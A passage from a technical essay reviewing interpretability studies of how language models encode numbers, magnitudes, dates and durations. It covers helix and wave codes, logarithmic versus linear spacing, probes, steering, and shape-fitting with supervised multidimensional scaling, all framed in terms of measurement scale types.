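They proved that such a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a number's remainder. The sum of a number's digits is a simple case of the construction in their proof. On average, this sum is larger for numbers ending in 9 than for numbers ending in 0, so it has a wave with period 10. But 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the digit sum 3, so the last digit can't be determined from the sum.

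The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same text and scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Probes for the remainder after dividing by 10 scored 85 on a transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM's peak was larger. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common it was, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe scores fell to zero.

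Even a high score here supports only a nominal scale for remainders, as with any probe that picks labels, but it does show which remainders a linear probe can distinguish. The transformer scored 96 for remainders after dividing by 2, 64 for 5 and 35 for 4, but close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the score for 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder after dividing by 5. This is possible because 2 and 7, which have the same remainder, are opposite each other on the circle with period 10. A linear probe needs the circle with period 5 to group them together.

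### Distances on the helix

Since the fits and interventions support the helix, at least for addition, we can work out which relations among numbers it preserves. Suppose that all its directions are at right angles, that each unit moves the activation a distance m along the line, and that the circle with period T has radius r_T. The line contributes mΔ to the distance between a and a + Δ. A circle contributes a chord of length 2r_T·|sin(πΔ/T)|. By Pythagoras,

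distance² = m²Δ² + Σ 4r_T² sin²(πΔ/T),

where the sum runs over the circles. The number a does not appear, so equal differences give equal distances.

However, larger differences need not give larger distances. With m = 0.1 and a single circle with r = 1 and T = 10, the distances are:

| Difference | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.63 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

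On this helix, 0 is closer to 10 than to 5, so straight-line distance cannot represent "differs by more than", a relation that an interval scale must also preserve. Distance along the linear component alone can represent it, because that distance is mΔ.

A strict digit code would fail even the test of equal differences. If its circles have radius 1, going from 38 to 39 changes the position on the units circle only, for a squared distance of 0.38. Going from 39 to 40 also changes the position on the tens circle, so the squared distance doubles to 0.76. Comparing such pairs could distinguish the two codes, which probes cannot do.

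In GPT-J, the distances between numbers below 100 do show a clear period of 10, and they tend to grow with the difference, though less than in proportion. The directions are not all at right angles, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line overlaps with the sine direction of the circle with period 100. If c is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, and r is that circle's radius, the squared distance gains the term

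4cmrΔ · sin(πΔ/100) · cos(2π(a + Δ/2)/100).

This term depends on a, so in GPT-J equal differences give only roughly equal distances. A relation that still holds despite this overlap would be better for testing equal differences.

### Shifts and doubling

Adding k to a number moves its activation by the same rule wherever the number is on the helix. On each circle, the angle-addition identities give the cosine and sine for a + k as sums of those for a, multiplied by cos(2πk/T) and sin(2πk/T). These factors are the same for every a, so the identities describe a fixed rotation. Adding 3, for example, turns the circle with period 10 by 108 degrees and the circle with period 100 by 10.8 degrees, and moves the activation three units along the line. Together, these changes form one affine map, S_k, with

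S_k(e(a)) = e(a + k) for every a.

Each number has a different position on the line, so S_k takes e(a) to e(b) only if b − a = k. The differences b − a and d − c are therefore equal exactly when the same map S_k takes e(a) to e(b) and e(c) to e(d), whatever the angles between the directions.

This result would mean little in GPT-J's full space of 4,096 dimensions. If 99 activations are affinely independent, some affine map there takes each one to the next, whatever order they are put in. But the helix occupies only eight dimensions, because one of its nine functions is always zero. Nine numbers and their successors are therefore enough to determine the map for adding 1, and the same map must also work for the other 90 numbers below 99. Researchers could test this by fitting the map to small numbers and applying it to large ones.

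No such map exists for doubling. Doubling a turns cos(2πa/T) into cos(2πa/(T/2)), a wave with half the period. The code already contains the wave with period 5 required for the circle with period 10, but it lacks the waves with periods 50 and 2.5 required for the circles with periods 100 and 5. An affine map can only produce weighted sums of the code's functions plus a constant, and no such sum equals a wave with period 50 on eleven or more consecutive whole numbers.

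Some models have more waves than the helix. Feucht and colleagues found periods 20 and 50 in Llama, and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a period near 2.5 in GPT-2 XL. With these waves included, the first missing wave would be the one with period 25, which the circle with period 50 requires. Adding it requires another with period 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. The sequence ends after ten extra waves because some waves with different periods take the same values on whole numbers.

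A network can still double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying waves together, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. But doubling takes a nonlinear step, whereas adding a fixed number does not. Computer engineers face a similar imbalance when they store numbers as remainders. Addition and multiplication are fast because each remainder can be handled separately, but division and comparison need extra circuitry, as *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026) explains.

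### Whether the network uses the line

If the computation did not use the line, the numbers from 0 to 99 would lie only on circles, and 99 would be next to 0. The scale would then represent cyclic addition, with a fixed zero and a full turn of 100. In the patching results for addition, removing the line reduced the effect only from 86% to 82% of the real activation's effect.

However, that comparison underestimates the line's effect, because Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted the circles without the line. From 0 to 99, waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 can reproduce about 62% of a straight line's variation, nearly all of it through the period-100 wave. The circles-only fit could therefore include much of the line's effect.

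Addition also needs something beyond these four circles. The sums go up to 198, and 57 and 157 are in the same place on all four, so the network must distinguish them in another way. Either the line or a wave with a longer period could do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a period of 200 is common in how GPT-J's neurons affect the answer scores, and suggest that it separates sums below 100 from larger ones.

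Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on addition and found that long waves, those with periods above about 10, mainly set the approximate size of the answer. Shorter waves selected the exact number within that range, and the model needed both kinds. This shows that the network uses magnitude, but not that it represents magnitude along a straight line.

If a model compared numbers by their positions on a line, it should be more accurate when the numbers are far apart. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. The model was no more accurate when the numbers differed by hundreds than when they differed by a few units, which suggests that it doesn't rely mainly on a line for this task.

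A researcher could test the line's role by changing it and leaving the circles alone. In "20+40=", for example, they could move the activation for 20 along the line to the position for 90. The position on the line would then correspond to a sum of 130, while the circles would still be consistent only with 60 or 160. If the answer changed from 60 to 160, the model would be using the line to determine the hundreds digit.

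### Interval, ratio or absolute

If the network does use the line, the helix supports at least an interval scale, because it preserves order along the line and equal differences through the maps S_k. An interval scale also permits any change of unit and zero point, φ′ = αφ + β, but the circles restrict this. On the circle with period 10, two numbers share a point exactly when they differ by a multiple of 10. Doubling the assigned values would turn a difference of 5 into 10, so numbers at opposite points of the circle would have values that belong at the same point. Fixing the value of one period, as with a full turn on the circle of months, leaves only shifts, φ′ = φ + β.

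Adding two encoded numbers also rules out the shifts. If every number's angle increased by δ, the sum of the angles for a and b would increase by 2δ, but the angle for a + b would increase by only δ. The extra δ is the same surplus as in "August plus March". A single clock-like operation can therefore work for all pairs only if e(0) is fixed as the activation that leaves every other activation unchanged when combined with it.

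With the unit and the zero both fixed, no permissible transformation changes the values, so the code is an absolute scale within its range. A ratio scale would leave the unit free. The code is an unusual absolute scale, though, because decimal periods rather than multiplication fix its unit, and the helix has no equally simple operation for multiplication.

The fits support the geometry in all three models, but only for numbers from 0 to 99. The patching results and the pattern of errors show that GPT-J uses the circles to add, which supports a fixed zero, although nobody has isolated the operation itself. Of these steps, the order of the numbers is the least certain because it depends on the line, or on a wave long enough to replace it.

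The periods come from the base people use to write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained networks to add six-digit numbers in other bases. Linear probes could read a number's remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, and by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10. A helix built on the base-15 periods would also have a fixed zero and unit, but it would put 0 close to 15, whereas the decimal helix puts 0 close to 10.

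## Number magnitude: a linear or a logarithmic line

The line in the number helix spaces the numbers from 0 to 99 almost evenly. Two studies seem to disagree about how language models space the activations for much larger numbers. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that activations get closer together as numbers grow, roughly as logarithms do. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) seem to have found even spacing, judging by their title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*.

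### What makes a line logarithmic

If activations preserve only the order of numbers, it makes no sense to ask whether they lie on a linear or a logarithmic line. The logarithm is an increasing function, so positions 0, 1 and 2 represent the order of the numbers 1, 10 and 100 just as accurately as positions 1, 10 and 100 do.

Whether activations encode number magnitude on a linear or a logarithmic line has an answer once we specify a relation for when two pairs of activations differ equally, such as "as far apart as". On a logarithmic line, equal ratios between numbers give equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. On a linear line, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 110 to 120, and the step from 100 to 200 is ten times as long.

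The answer still depends on which relation we name, as it did in the toy network, where ratios of activations were equal but differences were not. Psychologists have faced the same choice. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) discuss Warren Torgerson's suggestion that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, whether an experimenter asks for a ratio or a difference. If so, a single experiment can't show which relation it is, and choosing one is a "decision, not a discovery". Hagerty and Birnbaum add that a wider range of data and a few reasonable constraints can determine the relation. In the studies of activations below, researchers choose the relation in advance by treating equal distances between activations as equal steps.

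### Numbers near the powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues studied groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the group around 100 running from 81 to 120. Each prompt set three random numbers equal to themselves before giving the number of interest, as in "57=57, 980=980, 12=12, 103=", and they recorded the activation at the last equals sign. They then averaged the numbers' positions along the first principal component within each group and compared the steps from one group's average to the next.

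Their *scaling index* is the factor by which these steps grow from one group to the next. It is 1 for a logarithmic line and 10 for a linear one, where 1,000 is ten times as far from 100 as 100 is from 10. The table also gives the index for a second projection, which AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted using the numbers as labels.

| Model | Rank correlation with the numbers (first component) | Scaling index, first component | Scaling index, fitted to labels |
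|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Without labels, every index is much closer to 1 than to 10. With labels, the indices are usually higher, though Mistral's is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that fitting to the labels distorts the spacing, a general problem with supervised projections.

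The index means little for Llama 3.1 8B, because its first component doesn't put the numbers in order. For the other models, the rank correlations are high but don't show that the numbers within each group are in order. If a line put five groups of equal size in the right order but shuffled the numbers inside each one, the rank correlation would still be 1 − 1/5², or 0.96.

The number of digits could also produce a logarithmic pattern. The average digit count rises by about one from each group to the next, so a line that tracked only digit count would have an index of about 1. To check this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. In every model, the first component explained less of the variation for letters than for numbers, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. But in Pythia, the letter strings had a rank correlation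 of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers, so the compression there could come from length alone.

### Probes for the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, using 9,000 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. Every probe predicted the logarithm of the number rather than the number itself, because the numbers covered too wide a range for stable regression. "Linearly" in the paper's title refers to the type of probe. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer did no better, so they concluded that a linear one was enough.

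They therefore did not test whether a linear scale fits better than a logarithmic one. Their finding that a linear probe can recover the logarithm agrees with the results of AlQuabeh and colleagues.

The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but a strong correlation is easy to achieve over such a wide range. Each length from two to ten digits was equally common, so the number of digits alone would explain about 99% of the variation in the logarithms. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions clustered by length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, although at every layer fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the right number.

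In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) extended this to numbers in different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In Mistral 7B, one linear probe could read the logarithm of numbers in both notations, with a typical error of 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on scientific papers. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, so the two notations don't simply share a direction. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, the probe's estimates were too noisy to tell which was larger.

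Being able to read a number's logarithm from the activations also doesn't rule out a linear scale, since position along one direction could follow the logarithm while position along another follows the number itself. Distances between whole activations are more informative about spacing, because measuring them doesn't require choosing a direction.

### Weber's law and distances between activations

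In 1834 Ernst Weber described how the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount, which is now called *Weber's law*. If this *Weber fraction* is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12 and 100 from 120. Counting just-noticeable changes as equal steps gives a logarithmic scale. But the same pattern would arise on a linear scale if the noise grew in proportion to the amount, so a person whose judgments follow Weber's law need not be using a logarithmic scale.

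Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for both logarithmic spacing and Weber-like behaviour, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli put each stimulus in five sentences, averaged the activations, and measured how far apart every pair of averages was. He then compared the ranking of these distances with the rankings that a logarithmic and a linear line would produce.

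This comes close to testing an ordered difference structure, because it checks whether a and b are further apart than c and d. The rank correlations with the logarithmic pattern ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across both models, all three kinds of quantity and the 16 later layers. The linear pattern never fitted better than the logarithmic one. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic pattern and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Cacioli also fitted distances between powers of the numbers, n^β, where β = 1 is linear and β near 0 is practically logarithmic. The best β for numbers was about 0.01 in both models.

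These results are strong evidence against a linear scale from 1 to 1,000. They don't establish that equal ratios span equal distances, because Cacioli compared only a few smooth shapes, and he accepts that others could match about as well. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggest that models might use something like floating-point numbers, which store a number's leading digits separately from its size. A line of this kind could have equally long stretches from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, with the numbers evenly spaced within each stretch. The table compares the lengths of some steps, where each tenfold stretch has length 1 on the last two lines.

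| Step | Linear line | Logarithmic line | Even spacing within each stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 50 to 100 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 80 to 90 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The third line passes the test because its steps from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 200 are equal, but its step from 50 to 100 is five times as long. The positions of Cacioli's 26 numbers on this line have a correlation of 0.99 with their logarithms, so it would be hard to distinguish this line from a logarithmic one using his data.

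A follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), shows that the spacing isn't smooth. It examined six models near 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary improved the fit at all the later layers examined. For numbers from 70 to 130, the best correlation with logarithmic distance alone was only 0.14 to 0.44, depending on the model, and the extra distance raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. Linear and logarithmic lines are nearly the same over this range, so the low correlations are evidence against both.

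Digit count doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. In the main study, the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances after accounting for digit count, while digit count explained only 8–15% after accounting for the logarithm.

The models' answers show a similar mixture. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding a second measure, the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73%. By this measure, 100 and 200 are close. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%.

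### Comparing and steering magnitudes

To test behaviour, Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, using wordings such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75.2% of the time when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities, and its estimated fraction was 0.53. It scored 50% even on pairs of ordinary numerals, because it chose answers by their position in the question. The two models behave differently even though their geometry is similar.

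Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, although the activations for these were also spaced roughly logarithmically. But the questions mixed units, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it. The models might therefore be able to compare durations but not convert units.

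Cacioli then steered activations along a direction that predicted the logarithm of the number. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as steering in a random direction. At layer 23, where the distances matched the logarithmic pattern best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. The paper gives the change at this layer as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another. In Mistral, the ratio fell less, from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22.

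Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones the model uses for comparison, but he adds two caveats. The probe that supplied the steering direction fitted perfectly at every layer, but with only 26 points in 4,096 dimensions, it would have fitted almost any labels perfectly. Later layers might also use magnitude in a way that steering along one direction can't detect.

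As a check on the direction, he required the first principal component to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm. This check doesn't show that the direction is logarithmic, because the 26 numbers themselves have a correlation of 0.76 with their logarithms.

The contrast between layers might be partly due to when the model moves information away from the numbers. Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in Mistral during addition and found that replacing them at the numbers affected the output before about layer 14 but hardly at all after layer 20. By then, the model had moved the information to the end of the prompt. If Llama does the same when it compares quantities, changing activations at the numbers in later layers would have little effect even if the model had used their magnitudes earlier.

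Zhu and colleagues also steered Mistral along their probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 while it added four-digit numbers. The answer became larger 73% of the time. They counted any increase as a success, so this tests only order. In one example, the answer rose from 6,455 to 12,515, a factor of 1.94. The same push should turn an answer of 2,000 into about 3,900 if the model uses the direction as a logarithmic scale, or about 8,100 if it uses the direction as a linear scale.

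For exact addition, the model seems to rely more on digits than on overall magnitude. In "5678 + 1234", replacing the activation at the 7 with one for a 9 changed the answer from 6,912 to 6,932, as if the first number had become 5,698. Yet a probe can decode the value of the digits so far, 567, from the activation at the 7.

### Whether the findings conflict

Cacioli tries to reconcile the two original studies by arguing that a short piece of a logarithmic curve is almost straight, so linear probes can succeed on a line that is logarithmic overall. This is true of short ranges. Between 100 and 110, for example, the logarithm departs from a straight line by little more than 1% of its total rise over that range. But Zhu and colleagues' numbers ranged from 10 to nearly 10 billion, which is too wide a range for the argument to apply. Cacioli also describes their probes as working best with linear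 targets, but Zhu and colleagues used only logarithmic ones, so the two studies did not conflict.

The almost even spacing along the line in GPT-J's helix is harder to reconcile with these findings, because a logarithmic line would put 10 about halfway between 1 and 99. GPT-J may differ from Llama and Mistral, or a model could space small numbers evenly and compress the scale only over larger ranges. Measuring the distances among the numbers from 1 to 99 in all three models would help decide between these explanations.

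### Waves and a smooth line in the same model

Models that seem to have a magnitude line can also have a periodic code. For example, Štefánik and colleagues found a wave code in some models from the Llama 3 family.

A construction by Fu and colleagues shows how both can exist. Write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit and m is the number of whole tens, and let

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The vector A determines how the last digit moves the activation, and B determines how the tens move it. If A and B point in different directions, a linear probe can read both parts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a similar separation in Qwen2.5-Math for the numbers 1 to 9. The direction for magnitude was 88.8 degrees from the direction separating odd from even numbers, almost a right angle.

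The same activations can look mainly like a line when a researcher compares numbers over a wide range, and mainly like a circle when the numbers are close together. Suppose a model represents n by a position of 2 ln n along a line and by a point on a circle with radius 1 and period 10. From 1 to 1,000, the activation moves 13.8 along the line, but two points on the circle are never more than 2 apart. From 100 to 105, it moves only 0.1 along the line but 2 across the circle.

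Both studies that found logarithmic spacing used methods that hide periodic patterns. Of the 26 numbers Cacioli used, 16 are multiples of 10, which all fall on the same point of each circle with period 2, 5 or 10. AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged over groups of neighbouring numbers, which largely cancels those patterns. Cacioli never tested for periodic patterns because he planned to do so only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and they didn't.

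### Order, equal ratios or less

The evidence is strongest that activations preserve the order of numbers that clearly differ in size. The distance between successive numbers also shrinks as the numbers grow, and across several orders of magnitude, equal ratios correspond roughly to equal distances. This correspondence fails near 10 and 100, where there are extra jumps.

Exactly equal ratios would support a log-interval scale of the numbers. On that scale, the statement "20 is to 10 as 200 is to 100" would be meaningful, but the ratio would not be fixed, because the permissible transformations φ′ = αφ^β turn a ratio of 2 into 2^β. The interventions show only that moving along a magnitude direction can change comparisons or make sums larger. They don't show that the models use equal ratios.

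Compression may also vary with the training text. Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number n in a large sample of web pages fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. If a network devotes more space to common values, such a distribution favours a roughly logarithmic scale. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine models trained on four collections of text. Where large numbers were more common in the text, the models' number lines tended to be less compressed, and models with less compressed lines were better at comparing numbers. These are correlations, so training models on text with altered number frequencies would be a stronger test.

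A direct test of equal ratios could compare the steps from 200 to 400, 300 to 600 and 400 to 800. All these numbers have three digits and are multiples of 100, so differences in the number of digits and most of the known waves can't affect the result. On a logarithmic line, the three steps would be equally long. On a line that is linear between 100 and 1,000, their lengths would be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4.

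## Dates and durations under different questions

Most of the studies so far tested whether activations fitted one or two shapes chosen in advance. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead fitted seven shapes to the same activations and looked for the one with the smallest error. This comes close to choosing a scale type from data.

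The prompts describe three people and then ask about them. One begins "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", continues with two similar sentences, and ends "The first person that took a bus was". A different ending, such as one about who was born in spring, turns the same dates into a different task. Other prompts use durations, frequencies, times of day or cities instead of dates.

### Comparing shapes by their error

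The method, *supervised multidimensional scaling*, builds on ordinary multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of distances and looks for points that have those distances. Here the distances come from the labels:

1. Choose a shape and write down how far apart any two labels would be on it. For a circle, with dates written as fractions of a year, this is the straight-line distance 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference between the two dates.
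2. Use ordinary multidimensional scaling to place the labels in three dimensions, as close to those distances as possible.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to these points, using some of the prompts.
4. Apply W to the other prompts and measure the error in the distances.
5. Repeat for every shape and layer.

If xᵢ is the activation for prompt i, yᵢ its label and d the distance on the chosen shape, W should ideally minimise the loss

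L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

summed over all pairs. Minimising this directly is expensive, so step 3 uses ordinary regression instead. The method therefore amounts to a linear probe whose targets lie on the chosen shape. The error on held-out prompts is called the *stress*:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. A score of 2.3 means a stress of 0.10, or a typical error of about a third of a typical distance.

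The held-out prompts are only a partial safeguard against overfitting, because they contain new sentences and not new months.

### Seven shapes, four scale types

| Shape | Ideal distance between two labels | Nearest scale type | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 0 if they are the same, 1 if not | nominal | a nominal scale doesn't need equal distances |
| Line | their difference | interval | distances don't fix which end comes first |
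| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | interval | keeps the same comparisons of differences as the line |
| Logarithmic line | difference of their logarithms | log-interval | distances don't fix which end comes first |
| Logarithmic semicircle | the semicircle formula, applied to logarithms | log-interval | keeps the same comparisons of ratios as the logarithmic line |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | cyclic interval | distances don't fix the direction round the circle |
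| Discrete circle | steps between them, the shorter way round | cyclic interval | keeps the same comparisons of differences as the circle |

Some of these shapes give the same scale type. On a semicircle, for instance, a larger difference always gives a larger distance, as it does on a line.

None of the seven shapes represents order alone. If a model put dates in the right order with irregular spacing, the method would still pick the shape with the most similar spacing. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) describes versions of ordinary multidimensional scaling that treat the given distances as ratio, interval or ordinal data. On data from eight intelligence-test items, the stress was 0.227 for the ratio version, 0.080 for the interval version and 0.015 for the ordinal version. Weaker scales allow more freedom in fitting the data, so choosing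 the lowest stress would nearly always favour the ordinal version. UKP Lab's software package *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* now offers rank-based error measures, which would at least let researchers test order separately.

Stress also depends on the size of the plot. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, showed that enlarging or shrinking a plot can change which method has the lowest stress. At some sizes, a random arrangement of their data had lower stress than two serious methods. In supervised multidimensional scaling, the regression sets the size, so researchers can't choose one that lowers the stress. But regression pulls points towards the centre when activations are noisy, so some of the stress can come from size rather than shape.

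### Which shapes fitted

The table gives scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Given in the prompt | Question | Best shape | Second best | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date | who came first | circle, 2.27 | discrete circle, 2.21 | 1.85 |
| date | who matches a season | clusters, 6.85 | semicircle, 6.55 | 6.31 |
| duration | whose event ends first | logarithmic line, 2.94 | logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 | 1.87 |
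| frequency | who does it more often | logarithmic line, 3.57 | logarithmic semicircle, 2.02 | 1.81 |
| event from 1900 to 2000 | who is oldest | semicircle, 1.99 | logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 | 1.81 |
| time of day | who did it last | circle, 1.21 | discrete circle, 1.14 | 0.72 |

The circle ranked first for dates in seven of the eight models. In all eight, clusters ranked first for seasons and the logarithmic line ranked first for durations and frequencies.

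For cities, Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere scored highest in all three models tested, with 2.29 in Llama against 1.93 for the flat map. Distances along the surface came second, at 2.12. The gap between the sphere and surface distances is weak evidence about scale, because two cities that are further apart along the surface are also further apart in a straight line through the Earth. The models correctly identified which of two people lived closer to a third only 49% to 55% of the time, so a high score for the sphere did not mean they could compare distances accurately.

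### The same date at two positions

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so changing only the question at the end does not change the activation at "January". Any effect of the question must appear at later tokens.

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the activations at the date formed a circle, with the best fit at layer 3. At the last position in the prompt, the best fit was a circle at layer 6 when the question was who came first, and clusters at layer 2 when it was about seasons. The same date in the same prompt can have a cyclic scale at one position and a nominal scale at another, so a claim about scale must specify the layer, position and task.

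The shape that activations form can depend on the position in the prompt, the context and the task. Tiblias and colleagues found that activations for times of day formed a clear circle at the tokens stating the time, but no well-organised shape at the end of the prompt. Karkada and colleagues found that activations for months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that sequences of activations became straighter in ordinary text and in grid tasks, but in question answering the amount of straightening did not correspond to whether the model could solve the task.

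The labels changed along with the question, which weakens the contrast between dates and seasons. The first task used 365 days and the second used four seasons. If activations form four separate clusters, a linear map can usually move them to the corners of any shape, and nearly every shape scored above 6 on seasons.

The exception is the discrete circle, which scored only 2.8 to 3.0, mainly because of the shape itself rather than the activations. On this shape, spring is one step from summer, summer is one step from autumn, and spring is two steps from autumn, so summer must lie exactly halfway between spring and autumn. Winter must lie there too, but it should also be two steps from summer. No four points can be placed this way, so multidimensional scaling approximates the shape with a square. If the four seasons were equally common, even activations that matched this square exactly would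 score only about 2.86.

The season result shows that the model separates the seasons at the end of the prompt, which is enough for a nominal scale. It doesn't show that the seasons have lost their cyclic order. A fairer comparison would fit the same labels under both questions, for example by fitting season clusters to the activations from "who came first".

### Durations and their labels

The logarithmic line for durations agrees with the logarithmic spacing of number magnitude. But Tiblias and colleagues say the compression could be an artefact, because their labels were also spaced logarithmically.

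The list of durations contains 28 lengths, from 1 day to 4 years. Ten are between 1 and 10 days, and only three are two years or more. If a model placed the 28 lengths in order at equal steps, their positions would correlate at 0.99 with the logarithms of the durations. A good logarithmic fit therefore can't distinguish a model that spaces equal ratios equally from one that only ranks the durations.

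Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models scenarios with ten time horizons, from one day to 500 years, and measured the average activation for each horizon along a direction that separates short from long. A logarithmic curve explained 91% to 95% of the variation, averaged over layers. As a baseline, they also fitted a line to the horizons' ranks, which preserve only their order. This baseline is informative only where the horizons are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because even spacing would make the two fits identical.

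Neither duration task requires a logarithmic scale. Deciding who waters the plants more often requires only ordering the durations. Working out whose workshop ends first requires adding a duration to a start date, so a day should count the same in a long workshop as in a short one. The models did poorly on this second task, with accuracies from 9% to 62%.

### Close scores and bootstrapping

The main objection to choosing a scale this way is that several shapes often fit almost equally well. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the stress was 0.104 for the circle, 0.110 for the discrete circle and 0.117 for the semicircle. Both circles support the same scale type, but the semicircle keeps January and December apart.

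Tiblias and colleagues addressed this with *bootstrapping*. They drew 500 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, refitted every shape to each sample, and scored each fit on the prompts left out of that sample. The best shape ranked significantly above all the others in every task except one with only two labels, warm and cold, where any shape fits.

This shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts, but not that the winning margin matters, because resampling can make even a tiny difference significant without adding new prompts. Resampling also can't correct for a shape's built-in handicap, like that of the discrete circle for seasons. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several valid geometries at once and use different ones in different contexts, in which case there is no single winner.

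### Controls and interventions

As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and refitted the best shape. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score fell by 0.93 for dates and by 4.51 for seasons, to about 1.00 in both cases. It fell by only 0.22 for times of day, so the circle fits them barely better than chance.

Shuffling the labels lowered the score for seasons, so the labels must have varied from prompt to prompt. Swapping "winter" and "summer" in every prompt would have left the clusters and the score unchanged. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, each word keeps its random tag. This shuffle shows that the activations contain information about the date, but not that they arrange dates correctly. Shuffling whole months consistently would test the arrangement.

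To test whether the model uses the fitted shape, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first-layer activation at the date. Noise in just two fitted dimensions reduced Llama's accuracy, while noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses the information in those two dimensions. But noise would reduce accuracy just as much if they held the months in a scrambled order, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses equal steps or cyclic order.

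They also report that better-fitting shapes are associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but only in three Llama models that performed above chance. Across the three models in the main analysis, the correlation was −0.03.

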